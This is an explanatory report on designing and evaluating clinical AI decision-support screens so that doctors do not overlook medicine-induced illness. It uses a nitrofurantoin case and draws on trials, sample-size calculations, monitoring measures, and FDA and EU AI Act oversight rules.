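| The software can't receive medicines | "Medicines not used in this result" | Check them separately |
| The medicine list arrived empty | "No medicine list received; the patient may still take medicines" | Ask the patient |
| The list is old | "Medicine list last checked 14 months ago" | Update it |
| A nurse added a medicine later | "Nitrofurantoin recorded after this result" | Run the software again if it can use medicines |

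Permanent notices are easy to ignore, so one that appears only when something is missing may attract more attention. But a doctor who reads that the image software did not use information about the woman's medicines might give less weight to the opacity, even though her medicines do not make it any less real. Placing the notice beside the diagnosis instead of the marked area of the X-ray might reduce that risk. A trial should measure whether doctors ask about medicines more often and whether they still use the software's correct findings.

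### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

Software can also list several diagnoses with the findings that support or oppose each one. The combined view in Everett and colleagues' trial did this, but the trial could not isolate its effect. Such a list is useful only if it includes findings that distinguish the diagnoses. For the woman on nitrofurantoin, most do not:

| Finding | Pneumonia | Nitrofurantoin reaction | Does it help to choose? |
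|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, dry cough, breathlessness | Fits | Fits | Very little |
| Lung opacity | Fits | Fits | Very little |
| First dose eight days ago | No particular link | Fits well | Yes, it favours the reaction |
| Raised eosinophils the next morning | Not typical | Typical | Yes, it favours the reaction |

If the screen listed only the evidence for pneumonia, the doctor would see four supporting findings, all of which would also fit a drug reaction. Putting the findings that distinguish the two at the top would remind the doctor to consider the medicine. This works only if the software has the medicine's start date, or if the list includes a blank row that prompts someone to ask for it.

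Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied how smaller pieces of information affect doctors' thinking. They observed six intensive-care teams and designed eight kinds of cue, such as an unusual feature of the patient, a predicted risk or what other clinicians had done in similar cases. Then 25 physicians training in intensive care thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real sepsis patients from an anonymised database. Each had AI help with three of the four.

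For one patient, the unusual-feature cue was a history of heart-valve disease, which might have made extra fluid dangerous, but a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue spent more time looking for evidence to settle the contradiction, and they concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. A cue about features the patient shared with similar patients did not visibly influence anyone.

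The same method might draw attention to an overlooked medicine. The software found each patient's 100 closest matches and picked out what was different about that patient. If it also compared when medicines were started, "started nitrofurantoin eight days ago" would probably stand out among older patients with fever and an opacity. It could also pick out an unusual medicine unrelated to the illness, so the doctor would still have to judge whether the medicine could be the cause.

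Simply mentioning an option also seemed to influence the physicians. For another patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. With so few physicians, chance could explain the difference, but the result gives some reason to put "drug reaction" on the screen even when the software can't estimate its likelihood.

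One physician did think of a medicine as a possible cause of a patient's low blood pressure. The AI had predicted that the patient would do best without fluids or drugs to raise her blood pressure. Surprised, the physician looked for an explanation and suggested that propofol, a sedative often given to patients on a ventilator, might be lowering it. The AI had not mentioned propofol, and the study did not establish whether the physician was right.

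Surprise can also mislead doctors. Other physicians responded to unexpected recommendations by thinking of reasons to accept them. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any cue improved decisions, and the decisions they studied were about treatment, not diagnosis. They suggest removing one cue at a time from a display to test which cues help.

Explaining the AI's advice has mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another scoping review, cites two studies in which clinicians relied on AI about as much even when explanations were added or the AI was better integrated into their work.

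Citations can also make a suggestion persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians were more likely to defer to an LLM when they judged that a citation supported its answer. The analysis of how well they resisted its advice covered only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomize the citations, so the citations may not have caused the deference. Still, a genuine article about the symptoms of pneumonia would support everything on the woman's screen without showing that pneumonia was more likely than a drug reaction.

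The reasons an AI displays are most useful when a doctor can check them against the patient. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart and chest intensive-care unit, staff wanted to see the main reasons for each prediction. If "no recent medicines" appeared among the reasons for suggesting pneumonia, a nurse who had just heard about the nitrofurantoin could correct it.

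### Proposing the next test or question

SepsisLab, a prototype by Zhang and colleagues, suggests which missing laboratory tests to order. It graphs a patient's estimated risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, with a shaded band showing the uncertainty. Beside the graph, it lists the five tests that should reduce that uncertainty most. A clinician can select a test to see how much its result is expected to narrow the band.

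To choose the tests, the software fills in the missing results with many plausible values and calculates the risk each time. If the risk varies widely, the missing results matter. It then tries out possible results for one test at a time and finds which test would reduce the variation most on average. A separate formula determines whether to request more data at all:

e = −p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

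The software requests more data when the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis exceeds a chosen threshold. The uncertainty is greatest when the estimated probability of sepsis is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on past patients' records. Without any laboratory results, the model scored 0.79 for distinguishing patients with and without sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the 9.6% of results the method selected raised the score to 0.89, almost as high as the 0.90 it reached with all the results.

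The six clinicians who had criticised Epic's module liked the prototype, and all said they would use its recommendations. They tried it for about 30 minutes on past cases, and nobody measured whether they diagnosed sepsis more accurately with it. One warned that too much information at once could be a problem.

The same approach could select questions for the patient. Suppose pneumonia has a 90% probability and a drug reaction 10%, and that 80% of patients with a reaction, but only 8% of those with pneumonia, recently started a suspect medicine. If the woman is asked whether she recently started one, the probability of pneumonia rises to 98% if she says no and falls to 47% if she says yes. By the formula, asking reduces uncertainty by 39% on average, so software might rank the question highly.

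The threshold could still prevent the software from asking about medicines. At a probability of 90%, the uncertainty, e, is only 47% of its maximum. If designers set the threshold at half the maximum, the software would treat the diagnosis as settled and not ask. A "yes" would also more than double the uncertainty, even though it is the answer that would alert the doctor to a drug reaction. When a medicine could be causing serious harm, designers should consider the danger of missing it as well as how much an answer reduces uncertainty.

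SepsisLab would not prompt a question about nitrofurantoin, because it recommends laboratory tests that help to predict sepsis. A model would need to include other illnesses to suggest questions that mainly help to identify them.

### Accuracy signals

Another approach is to show how far to trust each suggestion. Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial measured the effect of flawed ChatGPT advice, tested such signals in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and the researchers had planted significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

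Half of the physicians were to see the recommendation alone. For the others, the panel also displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for the particular case. According to the trial's registry record, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

| Light | Average confidence of the three models | Intended message |
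|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Check this very carefully |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | The models agree, but the usual warnings still apply |

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, but the interval includes very small gains. The score covered all six cases. If the signals helped only in the three with planted errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. The signals could also have helped in the other three by encouraging doctors to accept good advice.

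The physicians received both signals together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The accuracy figure could plausibly help on its own. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell physicians in their experiments whether the AI had been validated, and they suspect that most assumed it had been and was free of errors. A figure below 100% would correct the assumption that it was free of errors. But the software may be much less accurate when it lacks the patient's medicine list than it was on complete test cases.

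Other evidence suggests that clinicians can disregard a confidence signal. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a study in which clinicians rated their trust in an AI's diagnoses of skin images. Their trust averaged 6.95 when the AI displayed high confidence and 6.96 when it displayed low confidence. It depended far more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they did not. Trust ratings don't show what clinicians would have done, so this result doesn't contradict Qazi's trial. The traffic light in that trial also came from other models and had a plain colour code, which may have made it easier to act on.

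### When three models miss the same fact

The traffic light probably works better for planted errors than for overlooked medicines. If someone changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, the other models can detect that it doesn't fit the findings in the case. But if the case never mentions nitrofurantoin, "pneumonia" fits everything the models receive.

Adding models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly approves 10% of recommendations. All three will approve the same wrong recommendation in 1 of every 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but in 100 of every 1,000 if every error comes from the same missing fact. The clinician sees the same reassuring agreement in both situations.

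Even models that estimated the risk correctly from the available findings would have this problem. In the earlier example of patients the software could not tell apart, three such models would all return 91%, even for the few on a suspect medicine. Their average would also be 91%, so the light would be the same colour for everyone. The green light also requires an average of 100%, which a model with realistic confidence would almost never give.

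The models in the trial also partly overlapped with the adviser, since GPT-5.1 helped to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This probably mattered little for errors the researchers had written. It could matter more in practice, if the model tends to approve mistakes it would make itself.

Using models from three suppliers does not add information about the patient. A better check for overlooked medicines would give one model something the adviser lacked, such as a pharmacy record with dates. Without such a record, the light could stay grey with the words "medicines not checked". The trial included neither arrangement.

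### Steps before accepting a diagnosis

A screen can require the clinician to do something before accepting a suggested diagnosis, such as entering a finding that doesn't fit it. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a clinician or team reconsiders the diagnosis and asks what else could explain the illness. Both are meant to prevent premature closure.

The wording of the required step matters. If it asked for a finding that doesn't fit pneumonia, the woman's doctor could honestly enter "none", because her fever, cough and opacity all fit and taking nitrofurantoin doesn't count against pneumonia. Asking "Which medicines did she start, stop or change before she fell ill?" would be much more likely to reveal the cause. A question about unexplained findings would become useful the next morning, when her eosinophil count came back high.

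Several trials with doctors come close to testing such steps. Kostopoulou and colleagues' late list worked much like a time-out, but it did not clearly improve GPs' accuracy. Everett and colleagues' trial could not separate the benefit of a second look from that of the AI's analysis, and Qazi's earlier trial had no comparison group that did not list opposing findings.

These results suggest that a pause should give the doctor new information or a specific question to answer. A doctor who only rereads the same findings may reach the same conclusion with more confidence.

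Timing may also matter. Physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to form their own impression before seeing unusual features, and were most interested in them when a patient was not improving. One clinician in the intensive-care teams wanted AI that would prompt staff to "take a step back and pause". For the woman, suitable times for a prompt would be when the eosinophil result arrived, when she had not improved by the third day, or when staff decided to change antibiotics.

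### Time and alert fatigue

Compulsory steps can become paperwork. At the hospital where Zhang and colleagues did their interviews, staff had to respond to Epic's sepsis alerts by confirming what they had done or explaining why they had done nothing. A nurse could silence an alert, but it soon returned. One emergency physician estimated that a team relying on the alerts would identify sepsis three to four hours late. Doctors had often started treatment by the time an alert appeared, and they still had to answer it.

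The paper gives the module's false positive rate as 87%, apparently meaning that 87 in 100 alerts were false. All six clinicians said they ignored the module. An emergency physician said she already had more than 20 interruptions an hour and that inaccurate alerts became background noise. This is called alert fatigue. Six clinicians from one hospital are too few to show how common it is, but their account fits what happened at Penda Health, where clinicians initially left many red alerts unresolved.

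Alert fatigue isn't inevitable. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the kidney alert became less effective over time or among clinicians who had already seen it more often. The alert appeared when the clinician was about to order treatment, and it named a medicine the clinician could stop immediately. The researchers acknowledge, however, that competing alerts may have weakened its effect.

A hospital can estimate the burden of a prompt before introducing it. In the Vancouver study, an adverse drug event explained the illness of 14 of 96 patients whose main complaint was breathlessness. Some of the studies of missed events found that doctors missed between 37% and 60% of them. If the same share were missed here, a prompt for every breathless patient would be relevant to a missed event about once in every 11 to 19 uses. If each use takes 30 seconds and the prompt always leads to the right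 answer, catching each of these events would take roughly six to nine minutes of doctors' time. This seems worthwhile, although the same prompt for every patient in the department would be relevant much less often.

Prompts also take clinicians' time. Visits were longer with AI Consult in the first Penda study but not in the second, so the time added by the same kind of software can vary considerably. To offset the time a new medicine prompt takes, a hospital could remove a less useful alert. It should also count how often clinicians dismiss the new prompt.

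### A screen for the nitrofurantoin case

The following screen is an untested illustration. In this example, a nurse has asked the 72-year-old woman about her medicines and recorded the answers, and hospital staff can see what her pharmacy dispensed. She is stable, so the X-ray result appears only after the answers are recorded.

| Part of the screen | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Recent changes | "Nitrofurantoin: first dose eight days ago, still taking it. Source: patient, 9:45; pharmacy record confirms supply." |
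| Time line | Medicines above symptoms for the past month, with a button to go back further. Fever and cough begin on day eight of nitrofurantoin. |
| X-ray result | "Probable opacity. This result uses the image only and does not identify the cause." |
| Causes to consider | Pneumonia, heart failure and a nitrofurantoin reaction, with the findings that distinguish them listed first |
| Missing information | "Eosinophil count not available" |

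Her long-standing ramipril appears on the timeline but not under "recent changes". The screen has no traffic-light rating, because users could read a high rating for the opacity as a high rating for pneumonia.

When the doctor enters "pneumonia", one question appears: "Could a recent medicine explain or contribute to this illness?" The doctor can choose "possible", "considered and unlikely" or "not yet checked", and add a reason. Without the last option, a doctor in a hurry would have to guess. Choosing it doesn't block urgent treatment, but it creates a follow-up task for the doctor or, if the department has one, a pharmacist.

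If the doctor chooses "possible", the screen shows the regulator's advice to stop nitrofurantoin, with a link to the order if the hospital is supplying the drug. The doctor can treat the patient for pneumonia at the same time and record that the cause is uncertain. The question reappears, with the new results on the timeline, if her eosinophils are high or she is no better on the third day.

If the woman had not mentioned nitrofurantoin and the pharmacy record were unavailable, the drug would not appear anywhere on this screen. The medicines row would read "history incomplete: pharmacy not checked", and someone would still have to call the pharmacy.

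## Testing the design and monitoring it in use

The screen sketched for the nitrofurantoin case might help doctors notice the drug, or it might only give them more to read. A hospital can find out by testing it with clinicians on written cases before using it for patients. Running the same case through the software with and without a medicine listed shows whether the software uses that information, but the hospital also needs to know whether clinicians use it.

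### Two versions of one patient

The most direct test uses paired cases, in which a case writer changes one fact about a patient and keeps the X-ray, symptoms and AI output the same. In both versions of the 72-year-old woman's case, the software reports "pneumonia likely". In one, she took her first dose of nitrofurantoin eight days before coming to hospital, and in the other she took it that morning, when she already had a fever. If clinicians suspect the drug about equally often in both, the start date isn't affecting their diagnosis.

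Each clinician should see only one version, chosen at random, because anyone who sees both will notice what changed. The alternative is to show each clinician both versions with a long gap between them. Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks before showing radiologists the same patient again, but doctors may remember an unusual story for longer than an X-ray.

Pairs can also expose a design that merely makes clinicians distrust the software. "Pneumonia likely" is misleading when the woman has taken the drug for eight days, but sound when the fever came first. A clinician who accepts every suggestion will do well on one version and badly on the other, and so will a clinician who rejects every suggestion. These results are invented:

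| Screen | Suspect the drug: first dose eight days ago | Suspect the drug: first dose after the fever began | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| AI label alone | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| AI label with a warning not to trust it | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| AI label with a medicine time line | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

If a test used only the day-eight version, the warning would rank first. But with the warning, 40% of clinicians also suspect the drug when it could not have started the illness. The timeline does better because, with it, clinicians suspect the drug mainly when the date supports it.

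The test should also include cases where the AI finds something clinicians often miss, such as a small collapsed lung. Otherwise a design that led doctors to ignore the software might appear to do no harm.

Marking "pneumonia" wrong would be unfair, because pneumonia is still more common than a nitrofurantoin reaction on day eight. The scorer could instead record whether the clinician lists the drug as a possible cause and what she would do about the next dose. Cases based on patients with a confirmed reaction give a firmer answer, but nobody can confirm the diagnosis in the altered version, because that patient never existed. A doctor and a pharmacist should agree on the expected answers first, as in the test of the software alone.

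A test case measures different things depending on where its writer puts the date the patient started a medicine. If the date is in the opening sentence, the test shows only whether clinicians give it enough weight. To test whether a design keeps clinicians from overlooking the date, the writer should put it where it would be in practice, such as on a separate medicine page or among the facts memorised by an actor playing the patient. Researchers can then record whether each clinician found the date and whether she used it.

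### How many clinicians to test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the AI label reduces the share of clinicians who name the drug from 60% to 45%. One group of clinicians reads the cases with the label and another reads them without it. The groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the hospital has to decide how often it can tolerate a wrong conclusion. The same reasoning applies to testing a new design that might raise the share from 45% to 60%.

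With a two-sided 5% test, if the label really makes no difference, there is a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. "Two-sided" means that the test looks for a rise as well as a fall. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With 80% power, the test would miss a true fall from 60% to 45% one time in five. The number of readings needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

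A reading is one clinician's answer to one case. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference, so detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many readings.

The formula assumes independent readings, as if each came from a different clinician. In practice each clinician would read several cases, and one who habitually asks about medicines will tend to do well on all of them. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. At 0, two answers from the same clinician are no more alike than answers from different clinicians. At 1, each clinician gets every case right or every case wrong. If each clinician reads six cases and the correlation is 0.1, the number of readings has to increase by this factor:

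1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5

Each group therefore needs 255 readings, which takes 43 clinicians, or 86 in all. For comparison, Qazi and colleagues' two trials had 44 and 72 physicians. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.2, each group would need 340 readings, or 57 clinicians.

A medicine must be the cause in all six cases. If it were the cause in only three, each group would need 68 clinicians. Cases where the AI is right are additional to these six and need their own sample-size calculation, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If clinicians accept correct suggestions 90% of the time and each reads six such cases, 43 clinicians per group would be enough to rule out a 10-point drop in acceptance caused by the new design, with the same power and correlation. Ruling out a 5-point drop would take about 142.

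Adding clinicians doesn't make up for a narrow set of cases. If all 86 read the same six cases, the hospital will learn a lot about those six medicines and little about others. Writing more cases and giving each clinician a random selection would make the result more general.

### A trial with real patients

Even a well-designed set of written cases leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, point out that clinicians in vignette studies can make only errors of reasoning. In an emergency department, doctors get facts one at a time, often while looking after several patients and dealing with frequent interruptions, and they may never collect a fact that the diagnosis depends on.

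Their trial tested Isabel Pro, a differential-diagnosis generator, at four Swiss emergency departments in 2022 and 2023. Each department alternated between using the tool and providing usual care, in a randomly assigned sequence. The analysis included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or non-specific symptoms such as weakness. The researchers chose these complaints because they are hard to diagnose, which should have made any benefit easier to see.

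In periods with the tool, a junior doctor took the history, examined the patient, typed in the signs and symptoms that seemed relevant, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Study nurses reminded doctors to use the tool, and the doctors used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients.

The main outcome was any sign that the first diagnosis might have been poor: death, unscheduled care or a change of diagnosis within 14 days, or an unexpected move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

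| Outcome | With the tool | Usual care | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sign of a poor diagnosis | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Diagnosis changed | 7% | 9% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 10% | 7% | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| No alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge | 79% | 78% | Not calculated |

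The tool had no detectable effect on the main outcome. The interval ranges roughly from a fall to 14% to a rise to 23%, so the trial doesn't exclude a modest benefit or harm. Unscheduled care within seven days increased, but this was the only statistically significant result among 15 secondary comparisons and may well be due to chance. Changed diagnoses fell from 13% to 7% among women but did not fall among men. Hautz and colleagues had planned that comparison but treat the result as a question for further research.

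The last row of the table may help explain the result. A diagnosis generator is meant to widen the list of possible diagnoses, yet about four in five patients left the emergency department with only one recorded diagnosis, whether or not their doctor had used the tool. Doctors may have considered the tool's suggestions and rejected them without recording them. They also discussed every patient with a senior colleague, who might have caught some of the same errors as the tool.

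The main outcome was also an indirect measure of diagnostic error. Emergency specialists reviewed the records of 50 patients with the outcome and 50 without it, and found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. Nearly half of the patients with the outcome therefore had no such missed opportunity, which would make a real improvement harder to detect.

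The trial is weak evidence about overlooked medicines in particular. Hautz and colleagues don't report how many of the changed diagnoses involved a drug. Only 121 patients had non-specific symptoms, and Nickel and colleagues found that doctors often missed a medicine as the cause in such patients. Doctors also chose what to enter, so the tool could not account for a medicine they left out.

Newer software may do better than Isabel Pro, which is an older kind of tool than an LLM assistant, but the second Penda trial found no clear benefit to patients from an LLM tool either. A good result with written cases is a reason to try a design on patients, but the hospital should expect a smaller effect with patients than with written cases.

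### Measures for everyday use

Few hospitals can run a trial of that size, but most can collect some information once the software is in use. Each of the usual measures has a serious weakness:

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted and overridden | A sudden change after a software update, or alerts that everyone dismisses | It does not show which suggestions were right |
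| Medicine list opened before acceptance | Whether clinicians look before they decide | Opening a list is not the same as reading it |
| Diagnoses later revised to a drug cause | Errors in real patients | It counts only errors that someone discovered |
| Review of sampled charts | Recorded medicines that nobody considered | It is slow, and unrecorded medicines stay hidden |

Acceptance rates are the easiest measure to collect but also the most easily misread, because they don't show whether doctors accepted the right suggestions. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions on each of two wards, and 900 are right on each. Doctors on the first ward accept all the right ones and reject all the wrong ones. Doctors on the second accept nine out of ten whether or not they are right, which comes to 810 right suggestions and 90 wrong ones. Both wards have an acceptance rate of 90%. To tell them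 apart, someone has to judge a sample of the suggestions, as the reviewers in the second Penda trial did with the red alerts.

Records of who opened the medicine list measure the problem more directly, provided that the time stamps show whether the doctor opened it before accepting the diagnosis. The hospital should start collecting these records some months before it installs the software. If doctors opened the list before 70% of diagnoses without the software and 50% with it, the software may be leading them to check less. But the records would miss doctors who asked the patient directly, and there would be no clicks to count if the screen always displayed recent medicines.

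Later revisions to a diagnosis are hard to interpret. In the Swiss trial, doctors who did not know whether the tool had been in use compared the emergency diagnosis with the diagnosis at follow-up. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* uses the trial's data to examine changes in diagnosis as a measure of quality. A hospital could separately count diagnoses later revised to a drug cause, but the numbers would be small, since only 101 of 1,196 diagnoses in the trial changed for any reason.

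A rise in revised diagnoses might even be a good sign, because a hospital that starts reviewing medicines on the third day will find more of its earlier mistakes. But if the woman recovers simply because her nitrofurantoin course ended, doctors may never revise her diagnosis. Diagnosis codes are a poor substitute for reading the notes, because few of the Vancouver patients with an adverse drug event had a code that clearly pointed to a medicine.

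Chart review can find errors that nobody noticed at the time, but a small random sample won't contain many. If doctors overlook a drug cause in 2% of visits, a random sample of 100 charts will contain two of these errors on average, and about 13% of samples that size will contain none. Reviewers could find more by concentrating on groups in which medicines often cause the symptoms, such as the breathless patients in Vancouver.

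The hospital could also concentrate its chart reviews on patients who came back or whose diagnosis changed. By a rough calculation from the Swiss figures, patients with one of the trial's warning signs made up 18% of the total but had about three-quarters of the missed opportunities. That estimate rests on only 100 reviewed records. The other quarter would be among patients without a warning sign, so the hospital still needs to review some charts at random.

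Knowing the outcome also makes a clue look more obvious to reviewers than it was at the time, so they should read the early notes and list possible causes themselves before seeing the outcome or the AI's suggestion. To find medicines that were never recorded in the chart, a pharmacist could take a fresh medication history from a small random sample of patients while they are still in the department.

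No measure is good enough alone, but together they can be informative. If doctors accept more of the software's suggestions and open the medicine list less often, while chart reviewers find more overlooked drugs, the hospital has good reason to suspect the software. The hospital should also repeat the paired cases after each significant update, because earlier results may no longer hold.

### What the US guidance asks for

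The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, explains which decision support software counts as a device in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It is not legally binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the law. Software for health professionals falls outside the device rules only if it meets four criteria:

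1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The X-ray software in the woman's case fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well it explains the result. A program that lists diagnoses from typed symptoms might meet all four criteria.

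To allow independent review, the guidance recommends that suppliers state what information the software needs, how staff should obtain it and how the supplier tested the program. It also recommends that the output alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A notice such as "No medicine list received" would do this. But a program that was not designed to use medicines would not report a medicine list as missing. The guidance also recommends that recommendations rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", so a buyer could ask the supplier of such a program why a recent medicine is not material to the diagnosis.

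The FDA links independent review to automation bias, which it says causes errors of both commission and omission. It reasons that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency has not explained when a decision becomes "time critical". It is unclear, for instance, whether the term would cover diagnosing a breathless but stable patient.

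One part of the FDA's guidance could make it more likely that a medicine is overlooked. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If a program has no record that the patient takes nitrofurantoin, it may well rate a drug reaction as highly improbable. Showing only "pneumonia" would then fit the guidance, on the supplier's reading of the data, but would hide the possibility the doctor most needed to see.

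### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suppliers must provide these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, monitor how they work, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

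These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set 2 August 2028 as the date they take effect for AI that is high-risk because it falls under existing product-safety laws. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that medical devices remain among the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly.

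Software already on the market by that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A hospital that buys a tool in 2027 therefore can't assume that Article 14 will ever apply to the tool, and may want to write similar requirements into the contract.

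The rules could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, to make medical-device law the main framework for these products. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, stated in a progress report (2026) that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

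Awareness is a modest goal. Hayden and colleagues' students could sense a chatbot's influence, but could not tell from this whether it was helping. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can explain the risk in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees in an hour. The paired-case test would measure whether users still notice the medicine, which would be more useful to suppliers and hospitals than a statement that users are aware.

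### Who answers for an accepted suggestion

Both sets of rules depend on a clinician to check the output. AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" and questions whether people can do this job consistently. When software rarely makes mistakes, its users tend to become less vigilant and may miss the few it does make.

There is still a good case for holding clinicians responsible. Unlike image software, a clinician can ask what a patient has been taking. Clinicians would have less reason to ask if they could shift the blame to the software whenever it suggested pneumonia.

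Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, argue that the clinician's responsibility for the decision can be a fiction. If nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, they say, the software has replaced the clinician's decision, even if the supplier sells it as support. Suppliers can insist that the clinician decides, while pressure to see more patients leads clinicians to accept the output with little review, making it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

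This objection is strong when the screen doesn't show that information is missing. If a technical fault kept the medicine list from reaching the software and the screen gave no sign of it, the doctor could not have known that the suggestion ignored her patient's medicines. The objection is weaker when the patient is awake and can answer questions, because a doctor can ask about new medicines without understanding how the software detected an opacity.

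It seems fairest to assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. The doctor should ask about medicines and consider the answer. The hospital should give her time to do so and make pharmacy records available. The supplier should say which information the software did not use. Courts may divide legal liability differently, and the division will vary between countries.

Fear of blame can also distort the measurements. If a hospital disciplines doctors based on its records of who opened the medicine list, doctors will learn to open the list and close it without reading it. The records are more useful for comparing two screen designs than for judging individual doctors, and the hospital should tell its staff this before it starts collecting them.
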